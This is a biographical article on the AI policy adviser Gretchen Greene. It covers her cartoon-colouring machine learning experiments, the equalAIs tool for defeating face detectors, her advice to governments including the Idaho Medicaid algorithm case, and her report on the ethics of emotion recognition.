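# Gretchen Greene: career and work in AI policy

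## Training, early work and posts held

Gretchen Greene is an American lawyer, mathematician and computer vision engineer who has advised companies and governments on artificial intelligence (AI). Computer vision software extracts information from images or video. In December 2025 she became the first Chief of Artificial Intelligence Strategy at Ropes & Gray, a large American law firm. According to Ropes & Gray (2025), her task is to speed up the adoption of AI across the firm's offices and practices.

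Greene's earlier career included government mathematics, tax law, steel sculpture and machine learning. Most of the evidence for it is in short biographies that she or her employers supplied, which rarely give years. Firmer evidence, such as conference papers and programme listings, starts around 2018.

### Degrees

Greene has a master's degree (MS) and a CPhil in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a law degree (JD) from Yale, according to Ropes & Gray's biography of her, *Gretchen Greene*. Biographies from 2018 list the same three degrees. None of these biographies gives the years she earned them.

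The CPhil, or Candidate in Philosophy, is a degree little known outside the University of California. It shows that a doctoral student has met every requirement for the PhD except the dissertation. Under the UC San Diego Academic Senate's *Requirements for the Candidate in Philosophy (C. Phil.) Degree at San Diego*, a department may recommend a student for it on "advancement to candidacy", the formal step before the dissertation. At UCLA, all doctoral students must take written and oral qualifying examinations before that step, according to the university's *Program Requirements for Philosophy*. The San Diego rules also prohibit a department from awarding the CPhil and then barring the student from continuing, though the student may choose to stop there. A CPhil is therefore well above a master's degree but is not a PhD, and Greene's biographies do not present it as one.

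The Somerville Times, a local newspaper near Boston, once described her as educated at "Yale, Princeton and Oxford among other institutions". Her professional biographies mention no degree from Princeton or Oxford.

### Mathematics, law and engineering

Greene worked as a mathematician for the US Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, according to *K. Gretchen Greene*, her author profile on the technology site Opensource.com. The Berkman Klein Center's *2018 Assembly Fellowship*, a set of biographies for a programme she joined that year, describes her as a former "national lab mathematician". These jobs may overlap, since the Department of Energy owns most of the national laboratories, which also do work for other departments. Her biographies do not name the laboratory or give the years she worked there.

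What she worked on is almost as hard to establish. According to the Belfer Center's *Gretchen Greene*, the fullest of the biographies, she wrote decision-making algorithms for autonomous navigation, "terrorist tracking" and Hollywood animation. The Hastings Center's *Gretchen Greene* and MIT Media Lab's *Gretchen Greene* make the same claim almost word for word, so the three pages are better treated as a single account. They also mention articles in science journals but don't give the titles. Her two technical papers from 2018, on drawing and colouring cartoons, belong to machine learning, although the mathematics in them is recognisably the work of a mathematician.

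She began her legal career at Ropes & Gray, where the firm says she spent "years" as a tax and benefits attorney. Ropes & Gray's *Bloomberg Law Highlights Appointment of Gretchen Greene as Chief of AI Strategy* (2025), a summary of press coverage, gives her rank as associate (a lawyer at the firm who is not a partner). Neither page gives dates for this first period.

Greene has also represented the United States in federal court, according to the Opensource.com profile. This fits with the Belfer Center listing the Department of Justice among the departments she worked for, since Justice Department lawyers conduct most of the government's litigation. Neither page gives the cases or her position. Her Assembly biography also lists criminal and civil litigation, complex corporate tax transactions, and policy work on international energy, water and transport. The Belfer biography includes the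 British House of Lords and NRDC Asia, part of the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, among her clients or employers. It is unclear whether she worked for them as a lawyer.

Greene moved from corporate law to steel sculpture. The Somerville Times interviewed her as a sculptor at Artisan's Asylum, a shared workshop in Somerville, Massachusetts, and reported that she had left Ropes & Gray to build her own business. She told the paper that she used her mathematical and legal training in the work, including geometry for bending and shaping forms. She was later, or perhaps at the same time, a director of the workshop, according to *K. Gretchen Greene*, an artist's biography on the site of Art in Embassies, a State Department art programme. The programme's office does not screen or endorse the site's content, so this too is probably her own account.

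By January 2018 she was an engineer again. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* introduced her as a computer vision scientist and machine learning engineer working with start-ups in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The longer Assembly biography describes that work as covering "everything from autonomous vehicles to QR codes in wearables", but does not name the start-ups. It also mentions earlier work as a ship designer and a Hollywood special effects artist. Later biographies call her an autonomous vehicle engineer without naming a company or a vehicle, so the scale of that work is unknown.

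### Teaching a model to draw giraffes

Her work on cartoons is far better documented. On 5 April 2018 Greene had a half-hour slot at PAPIs Europe, an industry conference on applied machine learning in London. The abstract, in PAPIs' *An Infinite Parade of Giraffes* (2018), opens with questions about what makes an artist's style recognisable and which parts of the drawing an assistant could take over, followed by the practical question of how little training data would be enough.

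The talk's technique is image-to-image translation, in which a model learns from matched pairs of pictures, A and B, to turn A into B. If each A is a line drawing and each B is the same drawing coloured in, the trained model can colour new line drawings. Greene used Pix2Pix, a model that Phillip Isola and colleagues had published in 2016. It is a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks. One produces a candidate B for each A, and the other learns to distinguish candidates from real examples. Training pushes the first network towards pictures that the second cannot distinguish from real ones.

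Pix2Pix needs few examples by the standards of the field, but the smallest training sets in its developers' experiments held 400 to 1,100 pairs. Greene was making the drawings herself in a computer Paint program. She put the number she was willing to draw at "Maybe 30" in *Using machine learning to color cartoons* (Greene, 2018), her plain-language account of the project.

She closed the gap with augmentation, which means making new training examples by altering existing ones, usually by rotating, shifting, scaling or flipping them. These changes add volume but little variety, because a rotated image of a giraffe still shows the same neck.

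The colouring project came first. In *DragonPaint*, Greene (2018) started with drawings of 40 flowers and 32 dragons and tested how far simple geometry could go in colouring them without machine learning. In a black-and-white drawing, the largest connected white area is usually the background. The next largest is the flower's centre or the dragon's body, and the remaining areas are petals or spikes. The dragon's eye can be identified by its distance from the background. A short program using these rules coloured about 80 percent of the drawings correctly. It failed where a line had a gap, where a back leg was separate from the body, or where a flower had a small centre and large petals.

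Those failures were the cases the model most needed to learn, and the program could not supply them. So Greene took pairs that the program had coloured correctly and altered them until they broke its rules. To teach the model about gaps, she erased part of a line in A and kept the old coloured B. To turn sunflowers into daisies, she placed each flower in a disc of radius 1 and moved every point from distance *r* to distance *r*³ from the middle. The rim stays where it is, since 1³ is 1, while a point halfway out ends up one eighth of the way out. The broad centre shrinks and the petals stretch inwards. Because she applied the same function to the line drawing and to its coloured version, the new pair needed no fresh colouring. (The function was useless for dragons, which it distorted almost beyond recognition.)

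She then added the standard alterations and elastic distortions. An elastic distortion shifts the points of a drawing at random, but smooths the shifts so that neighbouring points move together. This keeps a dragon's pose but changes its character, for example by making its snout short and fat or long and pointed. Combining alterations could produce what Greene called "half dragons in space", which resulted from cropping a picture and then sliding the cut edge back into view.

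The 40 flowers became 506 training pairs and the 32 dragons became 469. The flower model coloured whole flowers very well, including many that the geometric rules had failed to colour correctly. The dragon model did quite well on simple dragons, though it coloured some spikes wrongly. Both models had trouble with drawings that ran off the edge of the picture.

The giraffes were harder because the model now had to draw. In *An Infinite Parade of Giraffes*, published in November 2018 under the talk's main title, Greene (2018) treated a half-finished drawing as A and a more finished one as B. She saved each giraffe at three stages: the body, the body with mane and tail, and the whole animal with spots. She then stretched and distorted nine giraffes to make 398 sets of three, or about 44 for every original. Some stretches suited one drawing but ruined another. For example, a sideways stretch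 made one giraffe's front leg unacceptably wide but turned another giraffe into what she considered a decent "llama-giraffe".

Given a new body, one model added the mane and tail, then a second added the spots, and the results were good. A single model that went straight from body to finished animal drew the spots but left out the mane and tail. The difference was smaller for her dragons, with 20 originals. The two-step method produced good back spikes and fair wings, while the one-step model did much worse on wings.

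"Good" and "fair" are Greene's own judgments of drawings in her own style. Neither paper includes a numerical score or an outside judge, and according to the giraffe paper, the images were too poor to print without further work by a designer. The networks also contributed less to the parade than the title suggests. For a sample of "infinite wallpaper", a pattern that never quite repeats, Greene chose giraffes that her stretching functions had produced for the augmented training set, without a neural network. The inventive part of the work was preparing the data, which she did mostly with mathematics.

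### Posts in AI policy

Greene's move into AI governance began in the same months. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies how digital technology affects society and how to govern it, and the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory that combines engineering with design and the arts, jointly ran a programme called Assembly. It brought technologists and policy people together to work on a shared problem. The 2017 pilot dealt with digital security, and the 2018 round, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!*, dealt with AI and its governance.

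Greene was one of 21 participants. From 22 January 2018 they had two weeks of design and team building, a course on the ethics of AI and twelve weeks of project work. Her project was equalAIs, which altered photographs to confuse facial recognition software. She also became a research affiliate of the Media Lab. She already had her own business, and PAPIs' *Gretchen Greene*, her speaker biography for the London conference, lists her as founder and chief executive of "Greene Strategy and Analytics". Later biographies shorten the name to Greene Strategy and describe a consultancy on AI policy, strategy and risk whose clients included governments.

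Greene was also a research fellow at Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups that develops good practice for AI. She led its work on emotion recognition and wrote a report on the subject. She was a non-resident fellow at the Technology and Public Purpose Project, which worked on steering new technologies towards the public good and was part of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School. She still held both fellowships when the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State, announced her appointment as a senior advisor. Its undated notice, *Expert in Artificial Intelligence Named Hastings Center Senior Advisor*, describes a remit of scholarly analysis, policy recommendations and public speaking, with an emphasis on AI in health care. One of her first engagements was to be a talk on emotion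 recognition at a symposium in Hong Kong.

She returned to legal practice as a partner at Baker Thomas Oakley Greene, a small firm for start-ups and public interest clients. According to the Belfer biography, she led the firm's practices in data protection and privacy, AI policy, and business and human rights, as well as its work in the San Francisco Bay Area. The firm is now called Thomas Oakley, and its *Attorneys* list, which includes two associates who joined in 2024, does not include Greene. The firm still advertises that it has led the "multistakeholder, international development of AI and ethics best practices", which closely matches descriptions of her work at Partnership on AI and may reflect her influence.

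The table lists her posts in approximate order. A blank means no source gives a date, and "by" marks the earliest dated evidence of a post, which may have begun earlier.

| Organisation | Role | Dates | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory (unnamed); Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security | Mathematician | | Biographies, including Berkman Klein Center |
| Ropes & Gray | Tax and benefits associate | | Employer's announcement, Ropes & Gray; newspaper interview, The Somerville Times |
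| Artisan's Asylum | Director | | Artist's biography, Art in Embassies |
| Start-ups in Cambridge, Massachusetts (unnamed) | Computer vision and machine learning engineer | By January 2018 | Programme announcement, Berkman Klein Center |
| Assembly (Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab) | Cohort member | From January 2018 | Programme announcement, Berkman Klein Center |
| Greene Strategy | Founder and chief executive | By April 2018 | Speaker biography, PAPIs |
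| MIT Media Lab | Research affiliate (now listed as former) | By April 2018 | Institution's profile, MIT Media Lab; speaker biography, PAPIs |
| Partnership on AI | Research fellow | | Another institution's notice, The Hastings Center |
| Belfer Center, Technology and Public Purpose Project | Non-resident fellow (now listed as former) | | Institution's biography, Belfer Center |
| The Hastings Center | Senior advisor | | Institution's notice, The Hastings Center |
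| Baker Thomas Oakley Greene | Partner (no longer on the firm's list) | | Biography, Belfer Center; firm's staff list, Thomas Oakley |
| Meta | Senior privacy and public policy manager; led AI adoption for policy and legal teams | Before December 2025 | New employer's announcement and press summary, Ropes & Gray |
| Ropes & Gray | Chief of Artificial Intelligence Strategy | From December 2025 | Employer's announcement, Ropes & Gray |

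## Facial recognition and advice to governments

Greene's project at Assembly, equalAIs, built an open-source tool that altered photographs so that software could no longer find a face in them. According to the project's site, Daniel Pedraza managed the team, and the machine learning engineers were Dhaval Adjodah, Greene, Josh Joseph, Thom Miano and someone listed only as "Francisco". The site gives no further breakdown of the work, so Greene's share of the code is unknown.

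The team was worried about automated identification at scale. Cheap software could now process the pictures from public and private cameras, and whoever ran it could learn whom people met, where they went and what their habits were. According to the team, the US government was building a national biometric database in which 80 percent of the face entries had nothing to do with arrests, with many coming from driver's licences and passports. The team expected such government surveillance to discourage lawful speech, association and worship. It also expected companies' use of the same data to lead to harms such as stalking and identity theft.

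### The records request

As part of the project, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, sent a Freedom of Information Act request to the Department of Homeland Security on 16 May 2018. The act lets people ask US federal agencies for their records. The request concerned two of the department's agencies, Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration.

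The letter requested ten kinds of records, including the names of whoever had designed the agencies' algorithms, accuracy figures by race, gender and national origin, contracts with airlines and airports, and any legal analysis authorising the systems. The immediate background was a trial at Boston's Logan Airport, where JetBlue passengers flying to Aruba could board by having their faces scanned and matched by software to the passport or visa photograph on file. By the time of the request, face scans of departing passengers had spread to nine international airports, according to Privacy SOS, a blog of the ACLU branch, although the department had not published rules on how it would use the technology or keep the data.

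According to MIT Media Lab's *EqualAIs*, the team filed the request with partners. The letter names Miano and Pedraza alongside the ACLU branch, but not Greene. The ACLU's accounts date from the time of the filing, and it is unclear what the department released in reply.

### How the tool worked

Face detection means locating any faces in an image. Face recognition means judging whether two face images show the same person. A recognition system normally starts with detection because it has to locate and crop a face before comparing it with others.

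The equalAIs tool attacked face detection, but the project's full title included the words "Facial Recognition", and the Media Lab's summary refers to attacks on "facial recognition classifiers". The team may have used the term broadly, as in the letter to Homeland Security, where a footnote defines it to cover detection, recognition and any other automated analysis of faces. Defeating the detector stops an automated system at its first step, but recognition software may still be able to identify the face if a person or a different detector marks it out.

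The method was an adversarial attack, a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model misclassify it while people still recognize it correctly. Earlier researchers had used such changes to make a model label a toy turtle as a rifle. According to the equalAIs site, the algorithm works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would reduce the model's probability for "face", then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction. Each shift is tiny, but the effects add up because neural networks behave in a nearly linear way.

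An invented example shows how much small changes to a picture can add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a simple linear model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and detects a face if the total is above zero. The picture scores 3. Changing one number by 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, moves the score by only 0.002. Changing all 3,072 by that amount, each in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces it by 3,072 × 0.002, or about 6.1. The score is then −3.1, and the model no longer detects a face. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1.

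An attacker needs access to the inside of the model to calculate the right directions. The team did not have this for commercial detectors, which companies offer through an API (an interface that returns an answer without revealing the model), so it trained a substitute. According to the equalAIs code repository, the training data combined CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with an eleventh class of 6,000 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to match. The team then attacked the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and tested the altered pictures on other detectors. This relied on the known tendency of adversarial examples that fool one model to fool others.

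The tool also added two notices. Cloak & Pixel's *equalAIs*, a later team's description, reports that one was a visible watermark. The other was a message hidden in the image data, beginning "I do not consent to use of face detection on this image". The repository promised an interface for reading the message but did not yet provide one, so a company that wanted to respect the message had no ready way to find it.

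### Results, limits and the claim to be first

The Media Lab reports that the prototype successfully attacked "the major APIs". The repository lists tests on the substitute, local detectors and remote APIs. Neither source gives a success rate or the number of photographs tested, so the claim is hard to assess.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018), two other researchers, Bose and Aarabi, altered pictures so that a detector called Faster R-CNN found only 0.5 percent of the faces it had originally found. When they compressed the altered pictures as JPEG files, the detector found 5 percent. The compression result matters for equalAIs because its team invited people to post their altered pictures on social media sites, which commonly compress uploads.

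The team acknowledged that its tool had limits. It protected only pictures that people altered themselves, not those that friends, shops or government agencies took. It worked only while the detector's owner did not know or care about it, since the owner could retrain the model on altered pictures. Some attacks also made the picture visibly worse. The team replied that retraining defends only against known kinds of attack, and that even a tool that worked "only partially or briefly" would support a conversation about whether people should have a choice. This is a reasonable defence of a demonstration, but a weaker defence of a tool that people might rely on for protection.

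Greene's Belfer Center biography makes the larger claim that the team "pioneered adversarial attacks against the major facial recognition APIs". The team did not originate the general idea. *CV Dazzle* (Harvey, 2011) describes camouflage, created in 2010, designed to break machine vision while people could still see the wearer. In 2014 Google researchers showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a leading image classifier fail. The equalAIs site credits later work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues as the basis of its prototype. Attacks on face recognition were in print by 2016, when a computer security conference published *Accessorize to a Crime*, a paper cited in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

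One can more narrowly claim that equalAIs was early in using these methods against several companies' face detectors and offering the result to the public. It is difficult to say more without published test results.

### What became of the tool

Greene presented the project to technical audiences. In a talk listed in InfoQ's *Facial Recognition Content*, she demonstrated the attack, discussed facial recognition at airports and borders, and invited programmers to contribute. In a 2019 Wired article, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Facial Recognition Is Suddenly Everywhere. Should You Worry?* (2019), Greene, a Berkman Klein affiliate, argued that wider government use needed careful debate even if the technology was trustworthy. She said that people who know others can track them may stop doing things that Americans regard as basic freedoms. A more accurate system would make that problem worse.

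The team stopped updating the tool. Pedraza told Vice that "the win was people talking about it", in an article prompted by Fawkes, a program that University of Chicago researchers released in 2020. Fawkes alters pictures that a company might later use to train a recognition system, so that the system learns a false version of the person's face. An equalAIs picture was meant to defeat a detector that someone had already trained, so the term "poison attacks", which Vice used for both tools, fits only Fawkes.

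Fawkes had much fuller test results. It fooled systems from Amazon, Microsoft and Megvii every time in its developers' tests, but its success rate fell to 39 percent when fewer than 85 percent of a person's pictures in the training set were cloaked. Most people already have many unaltered photographs online. About a year after its release, people had downloaded Fawkes half a million times, according to the University of Chicago, and its developers were in a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft's face recognition service.

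By then some researchers were asking what happens to people who trust such tools. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) examined hats, clothing and eyewear designed to defeat computer vision, and warned that failing to test them adequately on real people could lead to harm. In 2021 a team called Cloak & Pixel formed to build on equalAIs and deal with face detection and recognition more broadly. Its machine learning workshop paper, *The Broken Shield* (2021), surveyed the available tools and drew on American product liability, consumer protection and negligence law to recommend how their makers should explain the risks to users. It is unclear whether Greene took part.

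Technical obstacles still limit the use of altered photographs against facial recognition. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested several ready-made attacks on recognition systems and found that they could become less effective depending on the system's face detector. Someone altering a photograph at home cannot know which detector will be used. Live cameras are even harder to evade. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, point out that people seldom have access to the images a surveillance camera captures and so cannot edit them. Researchers have therefore turned to things people can wear. In 2026 altered digital files still work well in many tests, but a tool like equalAIs does not protect someone walking past a camera.

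### Advice to public bodies

Greene gave her fullest advice to governments in *What might someone else do in five years*, an undated Commons interview from when she was an affiliate of the Media Lab and Berkman Klein. Her first recommendation was to "stop and think", and she used a street light as her example.

Many cities were replacing their street lights with LEDs to save energy. One city Greene had spoken to wrote a fairly open request for proposals, and some bidders offered to install smog sensors, microphones to detect gunshots, and cameras to watch what people were doing. The city realised that it was no longer just buying lights. Greene suggested that officials in this position should look for unintended consequences, ask what someone else might do with the system in five years, "when they're sitting in your chair", and consider whether the benefit is compelling enough to justify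 the added risk. The question about a successor is useful because officials can ask it without distrusting anyone now in office, and a camera that one administration installs for safety will still be there for the next.

Greene used credit scores as an example of a system whose use had spread beyond its original purpose. Lenders wanted the scores to help them decide on loans, but landlords now use them to choose tenants, and employers may look at them too. Greene noted that the law regulates credit scoring more closely than most other algorithms. Regulation still had not confined the scores to their original use, which suggests that a city cannot rely on its sensors being used only for their stated purpose either.

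She then compared two ways of making criminal sentences more consistent. The US federal sentencing guidelines are published rules that turn facts about a case into a recommended punishment, and they were created partly out of concern about judges' biases. Private companies sell software with a similar aim, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Greene regarded the two as "exactly the same idea" and approved of the attempt to reduce bias, but she objected to secrecy. If a secret score decides between five and ten years in prison, the defendant cannot see how the software produced it or tell whether the decision was fair. Computers also make such decisions cheaply and uniformly, so one bad rule can affect many people at once.

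When asked whether government staff can refuse work they consider unethical, Greene said that she avoided some jobs herself and that employees should question projects where they can. But she thought an employer was entitled to dismiss people who refused to do its main business, such as Google engineers who declined to work on advertising.

### The Idaho benefits case

Greene's advice on testing drew on a case she had heard an ACLU lawyer describe on a panel. As she told it, "Medicaid and Medicare" in Idaho had used a black box algorithm to set benefits for disabled people, and a coding mistake had cut those benefits by 25 percent. She said officials would have noticed if they had compared the new system with the old one, and that they could have introduced it in stages, tried it on smaller groups, or at least prepared for the phone calls.

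The case is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in January 2012. It concerned Medicaid, which provides public health insurance to people with low incomes. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home or in the community through a Medicaid programme that served about 3,600 people.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and software converted the answers into an annual budget. The software started with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and continued through the other items.

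The state changed the tool in July 2011. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Ninth Circuit, 2015), the starting amount fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The state also changed the weights and stopped counting the need for help with mobility. The cuts to people's budgets were smaller than the drop in the starting amount, because living situation now counted separately, but many budgets still fell that autumn. The state's notices gave people the new figure without explaining why it was lower.

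The 2016 ruling attributes the tool's unreliability to poor data and a lack of checks, and does not mention a coding mistake. The state began with 3,512 records, threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong and lost many more to mismatched identity numbers and missing information. One record showed a budget of $24 million. In the end the software used 733. (The court put the unused share of the original sample at 66 percent. By its own figures it was 79 percent; about two thirds is the share lost after the first 1,300 had gone.)

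Greene's figure of 25 percent is also hard to confirm. Courthouse News reported that the plaintiffs' complaint alleged cuts of "as much as 42 percent", but that is a maximum, so it neither supports nor rules out an average of 25 percent.

Her main point still holds after these corrections. The state knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little, although its own staff estimated that 10 to 15 percent did. Human reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, but the state abolished that review. People with the strongest complaints were presumably the most likely to request a review, so 62 percent is not the tool's overall error rate, but it should have prompted an investigation. Comparing the tool's budgets with the old system's would have shown who was about to lose money, but the state also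 needed to check budgets against people's actual needs to find out which figure was right.

Greene slightly understated how far the ruling went. She described it as setting requirements for notice and procedure, and urged governments to go beyond this constitutional minimum by giving people meaningful ways to understand and challenge important decisions. The court had already gone some way toward this. It held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It also told the state to write clear standards for appeals, ensure each person had a suitable representative, and let people use the assessment booklet as evidence. The state had kept the booklet out of hearings, citing the publisher's copyright and confidentiality. The "black box" was essentially a spreadsheet, which people could not understand largely because the state would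 not explain it.

Replacing the tool was slow. The parties settled, and in January 2017 the court approved an agreement that required a new, constitutionally adequate tool, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Officials planned to introduce the replacement in June 2022, until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns, according to a state account in the records of the Idaho Legislature (2026). ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders, to work with both sides on a new system. The small trial Greene suggested running before the launch looks like much less work than replacing the tool afterward.

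### The briefing book and work for legislatures

Greene also edited *Government Briefing Book: Emerging Technology and Human Rights, Vol. 1*. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) announced it in August 2019 as an overview for policymakers and advocates, covering facial recognition, autonomous vehicles and other uses of AI. The contributors included former Berkman Klein fellows Velislava Hillman and Jenn Halen. According to her Belfer biography, Greene was also a co-author, the 14 contributors came from MIT, Harvard and the Tunis meeting of RightsCon (a conference on human rights and technology), and the book went to governments and non-governmental organisations on six continents.

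According to the same biography, governments in "8,000 cities" have read her advice. The biography does not explain the figure, which could refer to a publication's circulation and does not show that 8,000 cities acted on her advice.

The Belfer biography is the only source for Greene's work for the British House of Lords and her testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. It gives no date or subject for the House of Lords work, and no bill or committee for the testimony. It also doesn't identify any work she produced as a fellow of the center's Technology and Public Purpose Project.

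## The ethics of AI that reads emotion

Greene's longest public work is *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (Greene, 2020), a report from her research fellowship at Partnership on AI, dated 30 July 2020. It covers affective computing, which Rosalind Picard, an MIT researcher whose 1997 book founded the modern field, defined as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotion or other affective phenomena". Those phenomena include interest and alertness as well as joy and anger. The definition is broad enough to cover a program that adds up the answers to an online mood survey.

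Greene thought 2019 might have been a turning point. Shops were choosing advertisements by shoppers' apparent moods, schools were measuring pupils' joy, and employers were scoring the faces of job applicants. Objections were growing too. Greene wrote that surveys in the United States and Britain had found almost everyone opposed to some uses in advertising and hiring, but this overstated the American result. In the British survey, only 4 percent approved of analysing candidates' faces for mood and personality. In the American one, 54 percent found it unacceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people react to public displays, and Greene noted in a footnote that some of them may have been objecting to identification rather than to the reading of emotion.

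### How she wrote it

The report grew out of twelve months of conversations in 2019 and 2020 with more than 200 people, including engineers, company founders, psychologists, journalists and civil liberties advocates. Greene also led meetings in the United States and Britain. She found that people from such different backgrounds first needed a shared understanding of how the technology was already being used, and she wrote the report to provide one.

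One of the discussions took place in September 2019 in Cambridge, England, at ACII, the main conference on affective computing. Greene joined Picard and three other researchers, Michel Valstar, Jonathan Gratch and Jianhua Tao, on the conference's first panel about misuse of the technology. According to *Ethics in Affective Computing*, a blog post by the face and voice AI company Blueskeye, Picard showed a clip of the robot maker David Hanson agreeing with a presenter that his robot Sophia was "basically alive". She used it as an example of how experts mislead the public.

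Some participants at the meeting wanted the field's leading journal to require authors to declare that an ethics board had approved their data collection. The journal did not adopt the rule, because of concern that it would exclude researchers in places without such oversight. But the researchers did make ethics the theme of their 2021 conference, according to Ong's *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

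Greene acknowledges Picard, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, and Daniel McDuff, Mary Czerwinski, Javier Hernandez and Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research. She especially thanks Peter Eckersley, Kira Hessekiel and Katherine Lewis for their work on the project at Partnership on AI. Several of these people were building the technology she discusses, and Microsoft sold it. Greene states that the views are hers alone.

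She also admits that her research was geographically limited, with most of the conversations held in the United States or Britain and all of them in English. The pandemic forced her to cancel meetings in Hong Kong and Brazil. The narrow range is a real weakness in a report on emotion, because cultures have different rules about showing feelings.

### What the software recognises

Greene largely avoided the terms "emotion recognition" and "emotion AI" because people used them to mean different things, often without noticing. Her argument starts with how developers train the software.

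For photographs, a developer usually hires workers to label each face from a short list, such as "happy", "sad" or "angry". A deep learning model finds patterns that connect the pictures with the labels, then uses those patterns to label new pictures. The people in the photographs almost never supply the labels, so the model learns to predict perceived emotion, meaning the emotion an observer attributes to someone.

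In a hypothetical photograph, an annoyed cashier smiles at a rude customer. A smile detector correctly reports a smile. A model trained on workers' labels reports "happy", which is correct by its own standard because most people who looked at the picture would choose that label. Only a system that could report the annoyance would be recognising what the cashier feels, yet someone could sell all three as "emotion recognition".

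This affects how to read an accuracy figure. Suppose a model agrees with the workers' labels on 90 of 100 photographs, so its developer can truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. If the workers' labels match what the people felt on only 60, the model could be right about the feelings on at most 70 photographs, and on as few as 50 if its ten disagreements all fall where the workers were right.

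Asking people how they feel doesn't entirely solve the problem. Researchers who work with signals such as heart rate often do this, using mood questionnaires to train their models. But as Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues (2021), in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, point out, the wording of a question can bias the answer, and people misremember their feelings. (Greene was a co-author of this paper, as were Picard and several of the Microsoft researchers she had thanked.)

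Greene's main example of careless language was the 2019 report of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In one place, the report defined affect recognition as a subclass of facial recognition that claims to detect personality, emotions and mental health. Elsewhere, it described a technology that claims to detect emotional states from faces, tone of voice or gait. The second definition includes systems that analyze telephone calls without any images of faces. Greene uses "face analysis" for any AI that analyzes images of faces, with facial recognition and guessing mood as separate branches. The distinction matters because a law against identifying people may not stop a shop from guessing their moods. Her former equalAIs colleagues had blurred the same distinction in their records request.

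Careful language leaves open the scientific dispute over whether emotions can be reliably inferred from faces. Greene says that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, in a 2019 review of the research, questioned whether facial expressions are universal and found "insurmountable difficulties" in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. Ong's milder summary of the same review is that software is very good at detecting facial movements, but that one expression can go with several emotions and one emotion can produce several expressions. Context helps in interpreting an expression. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams in which she looks angry, while the full picture shows her celebrating with a raised fist.

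A model of perceived emotion may predict observers' labels very well even if the observers are wrong, so this criticism does not necessarily undermine it. The criticism is a much more serious problem for an employer who treats the label as a fact about an applicant.

### Signals and uses

News coverage focused mostly on faces, but Greene wanted readers to see how many other signals developers were using, including voice, posture, choice of words, location, typing patterns and electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's electrical properties as a person sweats). People have little intuition about some of these signals, but she argues that they can still be useful and may even provide information that a human observer could not.

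Four of her cases show how little the uses have in common:

- Car makers track drivers' heads and eyes to check that they are awake and watching the road.
- A Walgreens shop in Chicago tested refrigerator doors that chose advertisements using the weather and AI estimates of a customer's age, gender, gaze and emotional response.
- Some American colleges predicted applicants' interest from how early they visited the college's website and how quickly they answered interview invitations, then used the prediction in admissions.
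- A social media company reduced the number of positive posts that some users saw, and those users then wrote fewer positive posts themselves.

The driver has an obvious interest in the system working, while the applicant may not know it exists. In the social media case, the company was changing people's behaviour as well as measuring it.

Greene says that she intends no value judgment by including or omitting a use. Her list is sometimes too broad for her own purposes. It includes software that diagnoses Down syndrome from facial features and wheelchairs that people steer with facial gestures, neither of which needs to infer an emotion. Including them is awkward because Greene criticizes loose categories in the same report, but they show that a ban on all "face analysis" would block some useful technology.

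### Questions in place of rules

The report centres on 39 questions in seven groups. Some could be used to test a particular product, while others concern society as a whole.

| Group | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Thinking big | Should we avoid some applications completely? |
| Existing frameworks | Does this technology need different safeguards from other AI? |
| Human and machine | Should human ability set the limit on what AI may detect? |
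| Accuracy and inclusivity | May a new company sell a product that works for only part of the population? |
| Privacy and other rights | Which data should stay on the user's own device? |
| Autonomy and best interest | When could it harm people to tell them what the software has inferred about them? |
| Transparency and communications | How should a company explain the difference between perceived and felt emotion? |

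Greene cites a study that supports the concerns about accuracy. In it, two commercial products attributed more negative emotions to Black faces than to white ones. According to Ong, the study used pictures of sportsmen, and the difference remained after the researcher accounted for how much each man was smiling. An employer using such a product could therefore rate a Black applicant lower than a white one who smiled just as much.

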